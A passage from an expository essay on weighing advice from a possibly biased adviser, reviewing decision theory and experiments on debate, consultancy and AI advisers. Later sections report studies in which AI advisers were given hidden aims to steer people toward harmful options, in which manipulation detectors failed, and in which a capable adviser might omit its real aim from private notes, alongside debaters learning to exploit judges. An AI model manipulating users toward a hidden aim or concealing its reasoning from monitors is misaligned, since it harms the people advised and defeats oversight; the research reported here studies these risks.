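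One critic objected that whether advice is harmful depends on human values, which are too complex for such a guarantee. Wyeth replied that the proof wouldn't need to specify those values, because it should work for a receiver with any values. Another critic pointed out that proving real-world advice harmless seems to require a perfect model of the world. This is a serious problem for advice like the contractor's. Wyeth hopes to extend the method to statistical guarantees and weaker kinds of argument, but acknowledges that most of the mathematics is not yet done.

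He later doubted that the plan was workable. An AI system can do a huge amount of computation during training, so it is very hard to limit what it might have worked out before you consult it. Without that limit, you can't show that the last five puzzles are too hard for the adviser. He still thinks the proposal could help theoretical research.

### Rules fixed in advance

For some decisions, the receiver can limit the damage from bad advice without knowing anything about the adviser's abilities. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) studies how to benefit from good advice while limiting the harm from malicious advice. One example is deciding whether to rent or buy skis when you don't know how long you will be skiing.

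The homeowner has the same problem if he can either rent props for his wall at 1 a week or pay 100 for a permanent repair, and doesn't know how long the wall will need support. The contractor says it will need support for years and advises him to repair it now. He can wait a while before following her advice. The table shows the most he could pay, as a multiple of what he would have paid if he had known how long the wall would need support.

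| When he repairs, if the wall still needs it | If she is right | If she may be lying |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Week 20 | 1.19 | 5.95 |
| Week 50 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| Week 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

If he plans to repair in week 20, he pays at most 19% more than he needed to when she is right, and about six times what he needed to when she is lying. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no rule without randomness can improve one of these figures without worsening the other, however detailed the advice. A rule that uses randomness can improve both on average.

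Delay also gives a dishonest adviser time to fake evidence. In *Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky, 2023), an investor waits for news that would show whether a start-up's product works, and the founder may be able to fake it. If the founder thinks the investor is about to give up, he has a reason to fake good news before she does. This gives her a reason to stop waiting earlier, which gives him a reason to fake the news earlier.

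She may do better to name a deadline and promise to act on any news that arrives before it. A dishonest founder can then safely wait until the last moment, which leaves more time for real news. If no real news comes, he will fool her at the deadline, so the promise helps her only if the chance of a dishonest founder is fairly low. The promise also relies on the founder wanting to abandon a product he knows is worthless, which someone who cared only about selling wouldn't.

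The homeowner could also make it a rule to get a second opinion on every large job from someone the contractor didn't choose. In the second section, an honest surveyor's disagreement cut the homeowner's estimate from 30% to about 5%, while agreement would raise it to 79%. With a fixed rule, he doesn't have to argue with the contractor about whether a job needs a second opinion.

Capping the stakes limits the damage if he is wrong about the contractor's motive. The fourth section showed that he could do well by letting a slightly biased contractor decide how much of the foundation to strengthen. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that if he knew her bias *b* and it was less than 1/2, the best rule he could commit to would be to let her choose any share up to 1 − *b*. If *b* is 0.25, this ceiling cuts his average loss from 63% to 50% of what he would lose by ignoring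 her.

A ceiling helps much more if he isn't sure what she wants. Suppose, as in that section, there is a one-in-four chance that she is a pure seller, and otherwise *b* is 0.05. If he lets her decide without a limit, his average loss is 102% of what it would be if he ignored her. If he lets her strengthen at most two thirds of the foundation, his average loss falls to 46%.

The ceiling will sometimes be clearly wrong. If the whole foundation is failing, both of them will want to strengthen more than two thirds of it. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the best ceiling can be this restrictive because the adviser would exceed it too often if she could.

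If he doesn't know how common large repairs are, he may do better still by choosing the ceiling at random. *Random Cap* (2026) proves that, in its model, the best random ceiling has a better worst-case average than any fixed one. The paper also cites earlier work showing that, under certain conditions, randomising doesn't help someone who knows the odds.

Judging each case separately lets the homeowner use facts that a fixed rule ignores. It should work better if his judgment is good and the contractor can't steer it. But if he allows exceptions, the contractor has a reason to make every case look exceptional.

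Suppose he always starts with a small first stage, except in an emergency. One honest recommendation in twenty is for a real emergency. Sellers make a quarter of all recommendations and falsely claim an emergency every time. Every 400 recommendations will then include 15 real emergencies and 100 false ones, so a claimed emergency is real only 13% of the time. By the formula at the start of this section, he should make an exception only if acting on a real emergency would gain him more than 6.7 times what he would lose by acting on a false one. He would do better to define an emergency in advance as something that doesn't depend on the contractor's word, such as an order from the building inspector.

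## Experiments in which people question a stronger adviser

The second section used invented figures for how often the homeowner would find no flaw in good advice and in bad advice. Researchers can measure something close to these figures by giving people questions with known answers and a more knowledgeable adviser, then counting how often they accept its advice.

In most of the recent experiments, the adviser is an AI system, because researchers want to find out whether people can supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do, a problem known as *scalable oversight*. Language models are also convenient advisers, since a researcher can instruct the same model to argue for a true answer in one session and a false one in the next.

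### Consultancy and debate

In a *consultancy*, one adviser argues for one answer, and the receiver may question the adviser before deciding. A *debate*, as in the sixth section, adds a second adviser who argues for the opposite answer. In a consultancy, researchers usually tell the adviser which answer to defend and assign the correct one half the time, so a receiver who always agreed would score 50%. In an *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so a receiver who always agreed would be right as often as the adviser.

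Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) both found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation bias* (2025).

To see how this can happen, suppose judges accept a weak consultant's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Half the answers are right, so the judges score (80 + 40) / 2 = 60%. If a stronger consultant raises those figures to 95% and 85%, the judges score (95 + 15) / 2 = 55%. A consultant as well prepared as the contractor in the second section would convince them equally often whether it was right or wrong, and they would score 50%. The finding is about how well people can tell the adviser's good arguments from its bad ones.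 It doesn't show that they would be better off with a weaker adviser, because outside the laboratory a stronger adviser would usually also be right more often, which this design deliberately prevents.

### Advice that is right half the time

The most detailed figures on this come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block less aerosol than surgical masks. The adviser was GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. In each consultancy session, the participant judged a claim true or false, heard the adviser's case and questioned it over three rounds, then judged the claim again. Over 448 sessions, participants' accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

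Rahman and colleagues also break down the results by whether the adviser was right and by whether the adviser agreed with the participant's first answer. You can use those figures to calculate how often participants agreed with the adviser before and after the session.

| Share of participants on the adviser's side | When the adviser was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 62% | 39% |
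| After the session | 84% | 63% |

The conversation raised agreement with correct advice by 22 points and with incorrect advice by 24. Participants already leaned towards the right answers because they knew something about the subject, but questioning the adviser didn't help them tell its true claims from its false ones.

The participants most like the doubtful homeowner are those whose first answer the adviser contradicted. Advisers persuaded 75% of them when the adviser was right and 51% when the adviser was wrong. Being persuaded therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of the adviser being right, compared with the second section's invented figures of 2.4 for an ordinary contractor and 1 for a fully prepared one. Advisers who contradicted a participant were right only 37% of the time, and among the participants they persuaded, they were right 47% of the time. Those participants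 would have done slightly better by keeping their first answers.

The average combines two groups that moved in opposite directions. Participants with mainstream views fell from 63% to 56% after questioning a single adviser, while sceptics rose from 59% to 64%. The 448 sessions came from only 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than 448 independent judgments would be.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics on which people have weaker opinions. Eighty people chose between two statements, questioned an adviser instructed to defend one of them, and chose again. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it looked into developing them and concluded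 that they weren't viable.

Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Of the 41 who started with the right answer, 18 abandoned it, while 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong answer corrected it. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. This rise seems more worrying than the change in accuracy, because a homeowner who leaves a conversation much more confident but no better informed is less likely to call a surveyor.

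### Advice that is usually right

Real advisers are usually right more than half the time, and people know it. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two studies in which participants knew the adviser was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The adviser was GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The researchers tested the model on every question beforehand and gave each person three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly. Participants gave their own answer with a probability, talked to the model for as long as they liked (typically about seven minutes a question) and then revised their answer. The instructions taught them several ways to cross-examine the model, such as clearing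 the conversation and asking again, because it tended to stick to its earlier mistakes.

On their own, participants were right 55% of the time. After questioning the model, they were right 71% of the time, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its original answers.

The reason is that participants were wrong more often than right when they overruled the model. The model was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and participants answered 72 of those correctly. Since they scored 71% overall, they must have rejected the model's answer on about 100 of the 576 questions it got right.

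Even so, they were about as good at questioning the adviser as the participants in the COVID-19 study. Both groups ended up agreeing with the adviser a little over 80% of the time when it was right and about 63% of the time when it was wrong. Receivers in both studies were therefore about twice as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. If the adviser is right half the time, a receiver's decision against its answer is a good reason to reject it. If the adviser is right three times in four, the odds that its answer is right start at 3 to 1 and are still about 1.4 to 1 after the receiver has decided against it. At this level of skill, overruling an adviser improves accuracy only if the adviser is right less than about two thirds of the time.

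The participants did learn something from the conversations. If all you know about an adviser is that it is right on three quarters of two-way questions, hearing its answer should multiply your odds on that answer by 3. On average, the participants multiplied their odds on the model's original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong, so they still moved toward its wrong answers, but less than toward its right ones.

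Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant had avoided the model's mistake. In 20 of them, the model had given the right answer this time. In another 12, the participant entered the wrong choice by accident, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from what it said. Questioning therefore exposed about a fifth of the model's 192 errors.

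The researchers also tested whether GPT-3.5 could improve its answers by copying the participants' questioning methods. They showed it one of each person's conversations and told it to question itself in the same style on new questions, where it normally scored 75%. The best participant's style raised this to 84.9%. But that person had mainly held very long conversations rather than found a clever way to test what the model said. The length seems to have given the model more chances to reconsider. Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their method worked well, but this made no detectable difference.

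### When people know things the adviser doesn't

An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging. People who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than they or the model could alone. The researchers thought cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. On questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to be right if they had sent the model more than one message. They sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

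A person who answers the questions they are certain about and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without judging any arguments. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers for certain, and the model is right 60% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. The person gets 30% right unaided and another 42% by copying (60% of the remaining 70%), for a total of 72%. The advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, so you can learn little from it about questioning an adviser who is better informed on every point.

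The reanalysis doesn't prove that this is what people did, or that asking the model more questions does harm. People probably ask more about the test questions they find hardest, and would get more of those wrong anyway. On the reading-comprehension questions in the same experiment, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, although people working with the model still outperformed it there.

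The policy would suit the homeowner only on questions where he actually knows more than the contractor, such as when the neighbour dug the trench.

### Checking the answer afterwards

In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers could check GPT-4's claims online. Each answered 48 questions on the same kinds of subject over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and gave a second estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using any AI and gave a third. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

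The participants finished with 74% of their answers right, slightly below GPT-4's own score. On average, the research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. The same was true of a later group who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues think that participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims around it. This could easily happen with one of their example questions, which asks which of two Lojban sentences means "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." In its explanation, GPT-4 correctly translates the opening words as "At the funeral, I", which a diligent participant could confirm by looking them up. But both sentences open with the same words, so confirming the translation doesn't help determine which sentence is correct. The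 participant only needs to check whether the one word that differs means "cry" or "scream".

Half the participants also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. The list for the Lojban question began with looking up that one word, but it also included checking the shared opening. The lists didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and in the first of two waves they did slightly worse than those without (72% versus 74%). Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction. A receiver who asks an adviser how to check its advice can't expect a good list, even if the adviser has no wish to mislead.

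Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106 people who had the adviser's help, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the adviser held anyone back.

The result suggests that it is better to research a question before reading the adviser's answer. Suppose the receiver does this and is right 73% of the time, the adviser is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on about 62% of questions, and 89% of those answers will be right. On the rest, the adviser will be right only 53% of the time, so the receiver knows where to look harder or pay for a second opinion. If he reads the adviser's answer first and his research drifts towards it, he can no longer use their disagreements to find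 the doubtful answers. In practice, both would struggle with the hardest questions, so the benefit would be smaller than in this example.

### Adding an adviser for the other side

People did better when a second adviser argued for the opposite answer. Carro and colleagues showed 92 people a written debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. In Rahman and colleagues' study, where participants could question both sides, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions.

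The table shows how participants changed their minds with one adviser and with two. The counts were calculated from the published percentages. For the COVID-19 study, they cover only the participants with mainstream views.

| Study | Advisers | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | One | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Two | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
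| Rahman and colleagues | One | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |

The second adviser mainly stopped people from being talked out of right answers, and hardly changed how many wrong answers they corrected. This makes sense if a lone adviser can persuade people of almost anything, while an opposing adviser makes sure they hear the case for their first answer when it was correct. The exception was sceptics in the COVID-19 study, who changed their minds in much the same pattern with one adviser as with two.

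The debate group in Carro and colleagues' study gained 16 points, but the gain might have been smaller if the group had not started well below chance. If people had changed their minds at the same rates from an even start, they would have gained about 12 points and finished at 62%. The evidence is also weak, because 53 of the 92 were right at the end, and people tossing coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The COVID-19 study had far more sessions and is better evidence that the effect is real.

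A simpler version of the same idea had mixed results in Recchia and colleagues' first study. Half the participants could read a ready-made argument for each answer before they questioned the model. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were more often right on the questions the model had got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so another experiment needs to confirm it. The participants who saw both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because the others were more confident in a model that was usually right.

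Debate also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right. In the COVID-19 study, participants' final confidence had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. (Lower is better, and always being 50% sure would score 0.25.) Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read a debate and found that 28% were at least 85% confident afterwards. Of that confident group, 75% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the pool.

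Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges do better in groups. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's majority vote. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it, or 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more. But when people discussed the debate in a chat room, their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63% while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. The homeowner might therefore ask two friends to read both contractors' reports and tell him separately what they think before the three of them discuss it.

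### Why the results differ

Several differences between the experiments come from what the judge can see. In the studies by Michael and by Khan and their colleagues, the advisers could read a source text that was hidden from the judge, so a debater could win by quoting the passage that settled the question. This resembles the homeowner's position in the fourth section, when an insurer and a contractor both had the gauge's record and either could show it to him. When the judge can already see everything, a second adviser can help only by pointing out something the judge has missed. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on many such tasks, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

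The effect of debate also depends on who judges, so results for AI judges are a poor guide to what debate would do for a homeowner. Human judges in Carro and colleagues' study made their largest gains with debate, but AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debate and could become much less accurate. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges instructed to imitate particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the real people.

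Experiments with AI judges can still help to explain when a second adviser is useful, because researchers can run them in large numbers and read everything the judge writes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave AI judges programming and logic problems with no information hidden. One strong model proposed an answer and defended it, a second copy of the model decided whether to agree, and the judge had to say whether the answer was right. In most other studies, researchers assign each debater a side to defend.

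Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of models that Elasky and colleagues tried. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected right ones about as often as before. The paper identifies two conditions that held in all three and failed in the other two. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's objection as something to check. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, the judge did much less checking once a critic was present, and treated the disagreement as one more opinion to summarise. Since there were only five pairings, this explanation is a plausible hypothesis so far.

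Both conditions are easy to apply to the homeowner's case. A neighbour who knows no more about foundations than he does is little use as a critic. A surveyor might help, but mainly if she points to something he can check, such as plaster dust inside the crack, and he goes and looks. Elasky and colleagues also found that one independent critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If that holds for people, he could ask the surveyor for a single written opinion instead of arranging for her to argue with the contractor.

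When researchers assign the adviser's side, judges do well if they are right more than 50% of the time. When the adviser picks its own answer, a setup called open consultancy, judges have to be right more often than the adviser, which is much harder. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with some method of oversight than with open consultancy by a modern frontier model. The later results from Carro and colleagues don't provide one, because their consultants argued for assigned answers. So the evidence that debate improves on a single adviser comes mainly from experiments in which the adviser is wrong half the time by design.

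### What the experiments leave out

None of these advisers stood to gain from deceiving the people they advised. Each argued for a false answer because a researcher had told it to or because it had made a mistake. An adviser with something to gain may behave quite differently, and the next section covers experiments with hidden incentives. Recchia and colleagues also point out that a model trained to be truthful may defend a falsehood badly when instructed to. That would make these advisers easier to catch than a practised liar.

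The advisers also hadn't prepared for the particular person they were advising, as the contractor had. Carro and colleagues asked each participant about their existing beliefs but didn't pass the answers on to the debaters. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of the contractor's practice is training that rewards it for convincing its judges. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argues that an open consultant should have such training before anyone compares it with better methods, but Recchia and colleagues' consultant had none. Carro and colleagues cite a recent experiment that did train AI debaters against a weaker AI judge. The judge became more accurate on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

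When participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study caught the model's mistakes, they often did so by getting it to contradict itself. This was the one kind of questioning that clearly worked, and preparation would probably affect it most. Neither a competent liar nor someone who was sincerely and consistently wrong would contradict herself.

The researchers also chose the questions, whereas a contractor can pick the cases where people are easiest to mislead. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe how debate performs on average, not how it would perform against debaters who could search for the claims a judge is most likely to get wrong.

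Finally, the participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies knew roughly how reliable their adviser was. The homeowner doesn't know whether his contractor is more like the model that was right three times in four or the one that was right half the time, and talking to her for longer won't tell him. If she is like the first, he should usually accept her recommendation even if she hasn't convinced him, but if she is like the second, he should usually reject it.

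## Experiments with advisers who have interests of their own

The contractor earns money only if the homeowner agrees to the repair. Researchers can recreate this in a laboratory by paying an adviser according to what the receiver decides. They can then test the most common remedy, telling the receiver how the adviser earns money. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is the one constant across policies on conflicts of interest.

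### Advisers who earn more from high guesses

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this remedy with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details. The 147 participants, all Carnegie Mellon University students, each served as either an adviser or a receiver for all six jars. Advisers, who knew that each jar held between $10 and $30, examined it closely and wrote down a suggested value. Receivers read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and estimated its value.

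Receivers always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers did too, but others earned more the further their receiver's estimate was above the true value. In one group, receivers saw a note about this incentive in large type under the suggestion. Advisers also recorded what they thought each jar was worth, and earned money for being right, so the researchers could measure how much the advisers exaggerated.

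| What the adviser earned money from | Did the receiver know? | Average suggestion | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosing the conflict of interest more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration, so receivers who were warned had to subtract $4 from the average suggestion just to reach the average that unwarned receivers saw. Cain and colleagues found that people generally subtract too little even when they know about the conflict, and concluded that a warning can leave people worse off.

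Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The strategic reason is that an adviser who expects the receiver to discount her figure raises it to compensate. The moral reason is that most people feel some guilt about misleading someone who trusts them, and they may feel less once that person "has been warned". The contractor who tells the homeowner that she earns a commission may then feel free to recommend a bigger job.

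The strategic reason is the same as in the fourth section's cheap-talk model, in which a rational receiver expects the exaggeration and allows for it. The students with the jars had no good way to do that, because they knew from the note which way the adviser wanted to push them but not how far she would go.

The design also removed concern for reputation, which restrains many real advisers, because the experimenter shuffled the suggestions and kept everyone anonymous. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers did have reputations to protect. They still warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, but add that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

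### Why receivers correct too little

A receiver who wants to correct for a conflict of interest has to estimate how much it has changed the advice. Cain points out that the size of the change depends on how tempting the adviser finds the money and how far professional norms hold her back. People also tend to think of bias as deliberate lying, when much of it is unintentional. The homeowner may decide that the contractor isn't a liar and so take nothing off the estimate.

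People may find it hard to ignore a number even when they know it is worthless. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestions came from someone trying to get them to answer too high, some that the person was trying to get them to answer too low, and some that the suggestions were random. High suggestions produced higher answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

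Cain also describes a mock trial by Hastie and colleagues in which the judge told jurors that the attorneys' recommendations weren't evidence. The median award was still $15 million when the plaintiff asked for between $15 million and $50 million, and $50 million when the plaintiff asked for between $50 million and $150 million. To help resist this effect, a homeowner could write down what he expects to pay before hearing the contractor's figure.

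Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it. For example, if a contractor tells a homeowner about her commission, she knows he is aware that refusing will cost her money. He may agree partly to avoid letting her down.

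Sah and colleagues found that this pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when the adviser didn't know that the receiver had seen it, and when the receiver could decide in private or change his mind later. The homeowner could therefore ask a neighbour how local contractors earn money, and tell his own contractor that he never signs anything the same day.

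### When disclosure helps

In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated and extended the coin-jar experiment's test of disclosure. He found that disclosure could help when the adviser knew only a little more than the receiver, but did harm when she knew much more. A likely reason is that a warning makes people fall back on their own judgment. Suppose the contractor overstates the cost of a repair by £10,000. The homeowner does better to ignore her if his own guess would be £5,000 out, but to use her figure if his guess would be £20,000 out, even though he knows hers is too high.

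This is bad news for the homeowner, who knows far less about foundations than the contractor does. Robertson also found that disclosing an adviser's conflict may hurt people when her advice isn't biased, because the warning leads them to discount good advice. Most of the advice from conflicted advisers was unbiased.

Access to an unbiased adviser helped most. Disclosure improved people's decisions when they had that access, because the warning then gave them a reason to consult the unbiased adviser instead of relying on their own guess. But Robertson found that laypeople were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice. This is another reason for the seventh section's rule of getting a second opinion on every large job.

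Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure works well. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that many of those results won't carry over to real advice, because the experiments made it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing the conflict was lying. By contrast, a contractor who has come to believe that most cracks need repairing will still sound sincere when she discloses her commission.

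### Trust in cheap-talk games

Economists have also run the cheap-talk game in the laboratory. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, found that messages carried less information as the two players' interests diverged, as the theory predicts. But senders told the truth more often and receivers relied on their messages more than the theory predicts.

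The receivers' extra trust was partly justified by the messages they received. Average earnings were close to what the theory predicts for the most informative equilibrium. Similarly, the pure seller's recommendation in the first section had a likelihood ratio of 1, but if 40% of sellers could recognize a sound house and were unwilling to recommend the repair for it, the ratio would rise to 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. A receiver who gave the recommendation no weight would then be too suspicious, while one who treated it like an honest contractor's, with a ratio of 9, would be far too trusting.

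The homeowner can't learn from laboratory experiments which mistake he is more likely to make, because students playing for a few dollars may have scruples that an experienced seller has lost. He will lose money if he gives one group of advisers the level of trust that suits another.

### AI advisers with a hidden aim

In the coin-jar experiments, at least some receivers knew what the adviser wanted. Several recent experiments use an AI adviser whose aim is hidden from the people it talks to.

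Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One version of the adviser tried to help. Another secretly aimed to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological techniques.

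| Share of cases in which people switched | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a harmful option, purchases | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| To a harmful option, personal conflicts | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| To the best option, purchases | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| To the best option, personal conflicts | 28% | 12% | 13% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 36% for the neutral adviser and 62% for the one with a hidden aim.) An adviser with an aim of its own and ordinary conversational skill got people to switch to a harmful option as often as one that also used the techniques.

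People were also poor judges of the adviser's motive. With purchases, 98% of those who had the neutral adviser found it helpful, as did 87% of those whose adviser had a hidden aim. Finding the adviser helpful was therefore only weak evidence that it was neutral (a likelihood ratio of about 1.1). With personal conflicts, the figures were 87% and 86%, so it was almost no evidence at all (a ratio of almost exactly 1).

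Suspicion was more informative, but rare. Among people advised on purchases, nobody with the neutral adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose adviser had a hidden aim and 29% of those whose adviser also used the added techniques. The researchers didn't ask about this directly, so others may have had doubts they didn't mention. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the adviser had a hidden aim, and then noticed nothing odd, should still have put that chance at about 46%.

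In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues measured beliefs instead of choices. Their 1,035 participants asked an AI adviser an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, one statement was that investing more is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Some advisers had a harmful hidden aim, some a benevolent one, and some none.

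A harmful hidden aim doubled the odds that a person would move towards the harmful belief. If 30% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the figure to 46%. The researchers took the second rating straight after the conversation, so the effect may have faded by the next day.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether software could identify the conversations that changed people's minds, by applying four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to every transcript. Most of the scores had almost no relationship to how far people's beliefs moved. The best, a general rating of how persuasive the adviser had been, had a correlation of only 0.14. A tool that is good at recognising manipulative language can therefore still fail to identify the people affected by that language.

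### A warning that worked, and where it came from

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a live warning could protect people from manipulation. All 488 participants talked to an AI adviser with a harmful hidden aim. After the adviser's third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the adviser could be manipulative. From then on, the display marked the replies in which the adviser was trying to influence them and let them see how and for what purpose.

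Without the warnings, people moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief that the adviser was promoting. People who were warned moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. They also trusted the adviser's intentions much less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among people who weren't warned. Confidence in their final beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

The warnings worked much better than disclosure did with the coin jars. One difference is that the human advisers knew the receiver had seen a warning and exaggerated more, while the AI adviser's behaviour didn't get worse. The AI adviser was the same in both groups and could respond to the warnings only through what participants said to it. The warnings were also far more specific. They pointed to particular sentences as people read them, while the note under a coin-jar suggestion stated the adviser's interest once.

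The result is hard to use because the warnings shown to the receiver drew on the AI adviser's private notes. Before each reply, the adviser wrote down what it was trying to achieve and how. Smith and colleagues also tried to produce the same warnings from the conversation alone. They gave up after two researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, while an AI classifier agreed with them hardly better than chance.

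Outside the laboratory, the company that runs an AI adviser might be able to read such a plan. But if the hidden aim is to sell the company's products, the receiver can't rely on the company to reveal it. An independent auditor with access to the system could be more reliable, but a capable adviser might leave its real aim out of the plan if it expected others to read it. The human equivalent is the contractor's sales notes, which she won't give the homeowner and could rewrite if she thought he might find them.

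The experiment also can't show how much a warning should count as evidence, because every adviser had a harmful aim and every warning was true. The same warning on honest advisers might have reduced belief in good advice just as much. If few advisers have a hidden aim, most of those a detector flags could be honest, as with the homeowner's test for sellers in the seventh section.

The timing of the warnings also mattered. At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone about the adviser's hidden aim. People who had seen no warnings during the conversation then lowered their opinion of its advice, but still rated it more highly than people who had seen warnings. This fits Cain's observation that beliefs don't fully return to where they were after the evidence for them is discredited.

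Most warned participants didn't confront the adviser. In about 40% of their messages, they carried on with the conversation. They challenged its reasoning or facts in 28% of messages and its motives in under 5%. Participants who more often went along with the adviser tended to move further towards its aim. But people who were harder to persuade may also have argued more, so this doesn't show that arguing protects anyone.

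### Beliefs, preferences and money

Shen and colleagues and Smith and colleagues asked people what they believed, and Sabour and colleagues asked which option they preferred in an imaginary situation. A person may say that risky investments are usually worth it and still leave their savings where they are. In the experiment with live warnings, the effect on whether people planned to act on the advice was smaller than the effect on their trust in the adviser's intentions. Even then, people were only saying what they would do, with nothing at stake.

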